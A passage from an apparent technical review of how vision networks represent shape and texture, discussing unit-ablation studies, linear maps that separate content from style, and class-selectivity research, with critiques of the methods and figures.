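The losses from removing shape units and removing texture units differ by only 0.4 percentage points in the ImageNet-trained network and 2.1 in the other. Removing units from the remainder caused more than four-fifths of the loss caused by removing either of the other groups. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from removing 300 units, whatever they respond to. A unit can also rank high on both lists, which would make the two removals more alike.

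Removing shape units hurt the stylised-trained network more than the ImageNet-trained one, but so did removing texture units or units from the remainder. Islam and colleagues emphasise the shape result and conclude that the stylised-trained network relies more on shape units. The two read-out networks may also not have been comparable. The ImageNet-trained network's starting score matches the one reported for a one-layer read-out, while the stylised-trained network's matches the one for a three-layer read-out.

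When the task was only to separate objects from the background, the results went against the expected pattern. In the ImageNet-trained network, removing shape units lowered the score to 61.6%, and removing texture units lowered it to 66.3%. In the stylised-trained network, removing shape units lowered the score to 58.6%, and removing texture units lowered it to 55.0%, so its supposed texture units mattered more for finding objects than its shape units did.

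A second experiment supports the ranking somewhat better. The researchers kept only the top shape units or the top texture units and trained a new read-out network on them. Texture units gave better segmentation in the network trained on ImageNet, while shape units gave better segmentation in the network trained on stylised images. But training a new read-out network, like decoding, tests what information a group of units contains, not whether the original network used it.

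### Combinations of units

A network may keep shape and texture apart even if no single unit does. In this invented example, each of two units responds to both cues:

| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 1 + unit 2 | Unit 1 − unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat shape, cat fur | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Cat shape, elephant skin | 2 | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Elephant shape, cat fur | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Elephant shape, elephant skin | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

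Shape and texture each account for half the variation in both units. The sum of the two units depends only on shape, and the difference depends only on texture. A later layer could compute the sum or the difference with a single set of weights.

Saha and colleagues looked for such combinations in vision networks. They used the words "content" for an image's objects and layout, and "style" for its texture, colours and brushwork. They combined 800 photographs with 800 paintings to make 640,000 training images, then tried to divide a network's second-to-last layer into a content part, a style part and a remainder. They compared three methods:

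- Sorting puts each unit in one part without changing it.
- Rotation replaces the units with combinations that are at right angles to one another, like the sum and difference in the example.
- A general linear map allows combinations at other angles and can also stretch or shrink them.

Training drew images with the same content together in the content part and images with the same style together in the style part. The test set combined 100 new photographs with 100 new paintings. For every test image, the researchers found its 99 nearest neighbours in each part (as many as share its content, or its style) and computed

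content ratio = share with the same content in the content part / share with the same content in the style part

The style ratio is the corresponding figure for style. A ratio of 1 means that the two parts find matches equally well, so the method has not separated them.

| Network | Content ratio, sorted units | Style ratio, sorted units | Content ratio, linear map | Style ratio, linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
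| Swin-Base | 1.02 | 1.10 | 5.3 | 16.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 1.75 | 0.95 | 10.1 | 15.3 |
| ViT-Base | 1.03 | 0.98 | 2.8 | 11.8 |
| VGG-16 | 0.88 | 2.11 | 3.8 | 11.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.04 | 1.29 | 1.17 | 1.17 |

In Swin-Base, sorting the units barely separated content from style, rotation gave ratios of 2.6 and 7.2, and the general linear map separated them well. To test whether the linear map was flexible enough to find two parts in any set of activations, the researchers shuffled the content and style labels during training. The map's ratios stayed close to 1, so the separation depends on something already present in the network's activations.

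Saha and colleagues also applied the Swin-Base map to the 2018 cue-conflict images. The content part was better at finding images with the same shape class, and the style part was better at finding images with the same texture class. But texture matches were common in both parts, so the content part was not free of texture. They think this is partly because the task was easy, since a match only had to come from the same texture class. Some images could also have matched because they were made from the same texture photograph. In another test, which avoids texture almost entirely, the content part was much better than the style part at matching a silhouette with the edge drawing of the same object.

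The linear map failed to separate content from style in every ResNet that Saha and colleagues tested. This exception is important because much of the research on shape bias uses ResNet-50. They suggest that ResNets encode style in a form that is harder to separate linearly. The method works well on VGG-16 and ConvNeXt, which are also convolutional, so convolution itself can't be the reason.

The search may also have failed to find a good map for ResNet-50. Every way of sorting the units is a linear map, so the best linear map should fit the training images at least as well as the best sorting. Yet ResNet-50's style ratio was lower with the linear map (1.17) than with sorting (1.29). Either the search stopped at a poor solution, or the map did not work as well on new images. The researchers acknowledge that the results are sensitive to the training settings. Until someone resolves this, the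 result for Swin-Base shouldn't be assumed to hold for ResNet-50.

The vision experiments also don't show that the networks' labels depend on the two parts. The paper's abstract mentions ablation for vision models, but the researchers tested those models only by looking for similar images. They did ablate the recurrent networks, setting each part to zero and measuring the effect on each task. They propose a similar test for vision: removing the content part to see whether object recognition suffers while texture judgements do not. This test matters because a general linear map can magnify directions along which the original activations hardly vary, so two parts could be easy to separate after mapping and still have little influence on the label.

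### Whether selective units affect the output

Units that respond mainly to one class can matter a great deal to a trained network. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time from networks including an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. One unit in its last convolutional layer was most active for pictures of beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls reduced accuracy on waterfalls by 50%.

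For more than half of the units in that layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%. Choosing the worst-affected of 365 classes exaggerates these effects somewhat, since chance will make some classes look worse. But in the examples shown, the classes that lost the most accuracy matched what the unit responded to, which chance can't explain. Removing the five units that mattered most to a class lowered accuracy on it by about 28% on average, and removing the top ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing randomly chosen units made almost no difference.

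A network doesn't have to learn selective units to classify well, however. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, measured each unit's class selectivity as

(highest class average − average for the other classes) / (highest class average + average for the other classes)

A unit with an average activation of 6 for cats and 2 for everything else scores 0.5 on the selectivity index. The researchers added this index to the training objective to reward or penalise selectivity in all the units at once. Penalising it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy by more than 2% on TinyImageNet. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the penalty could cut average selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting accuracy, or about 20 with a loss of only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made all the networks worse.

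Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations of units they could find. The penalty had reduced selectivity in these combinations too, so the selectivity had not simply moved there from single units.

These results are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. A network that has learned a bed unit may depend on it even if another network could learn to recognise bedrooms without one. Leavitt and Morcos also point out that removing a single unit can make what it responds to seem less important than it is, because other units may carry the same information.

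A unit's selectivity for a class does not show whether it responds to shape or texture. The bed unit might respond to the outline of a headboard, the folds of a blanket or both, and removing it would harm the recognition of bedrooms in each case. The removal experiments show that the network uses the unit to recognize bedrooms, but identifying the cue it responds to would require a set of images that crosses shapes with textures.

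### What this means for describing single units

An accurate description of a single unit can give little information about how the network represents shape. Unit 1 in the invented example responds equally to cat shape and cat fur, and a test with crossed images would correctly show this. Someone who tested both units separately might conclude that the network mixes the two cues, although the sum and difference of the units' responses separate them completely. Esser and colleagues go further and argue that an individual unit cannot be assigned a meaning when concepts are spread over many units. Zhou and colleagues' bed and waterfall units suggest that this is too strong as a general rule, at least for some units in the upper layers of AlexNet.

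Researchers can test a weighted sum of units in the same way as a single unit. The sum also gives one number for each image, so they can split its variation into parts due to shape, texture and their interaction. But with 2,048 units, it is easy to find weights that separate a few hundred images by chance. Researchers should therefore choose the weights using one set of photographs and textures and test the sum on another.

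Removing the unit or combination would then test whether the network uses it. If a unit responds to cat shape and the network relies on it, setting it to zero should reduce how often the network labels images with a cat's outline and another animal's texture as "cat". It should have much less effect on how often the network labels images with cat fur and another animal's outline as "cat". If neither number changes, other units may still be supplying the same information, and the researcher would have to remove them together before concluding that the network doesn't use that information.
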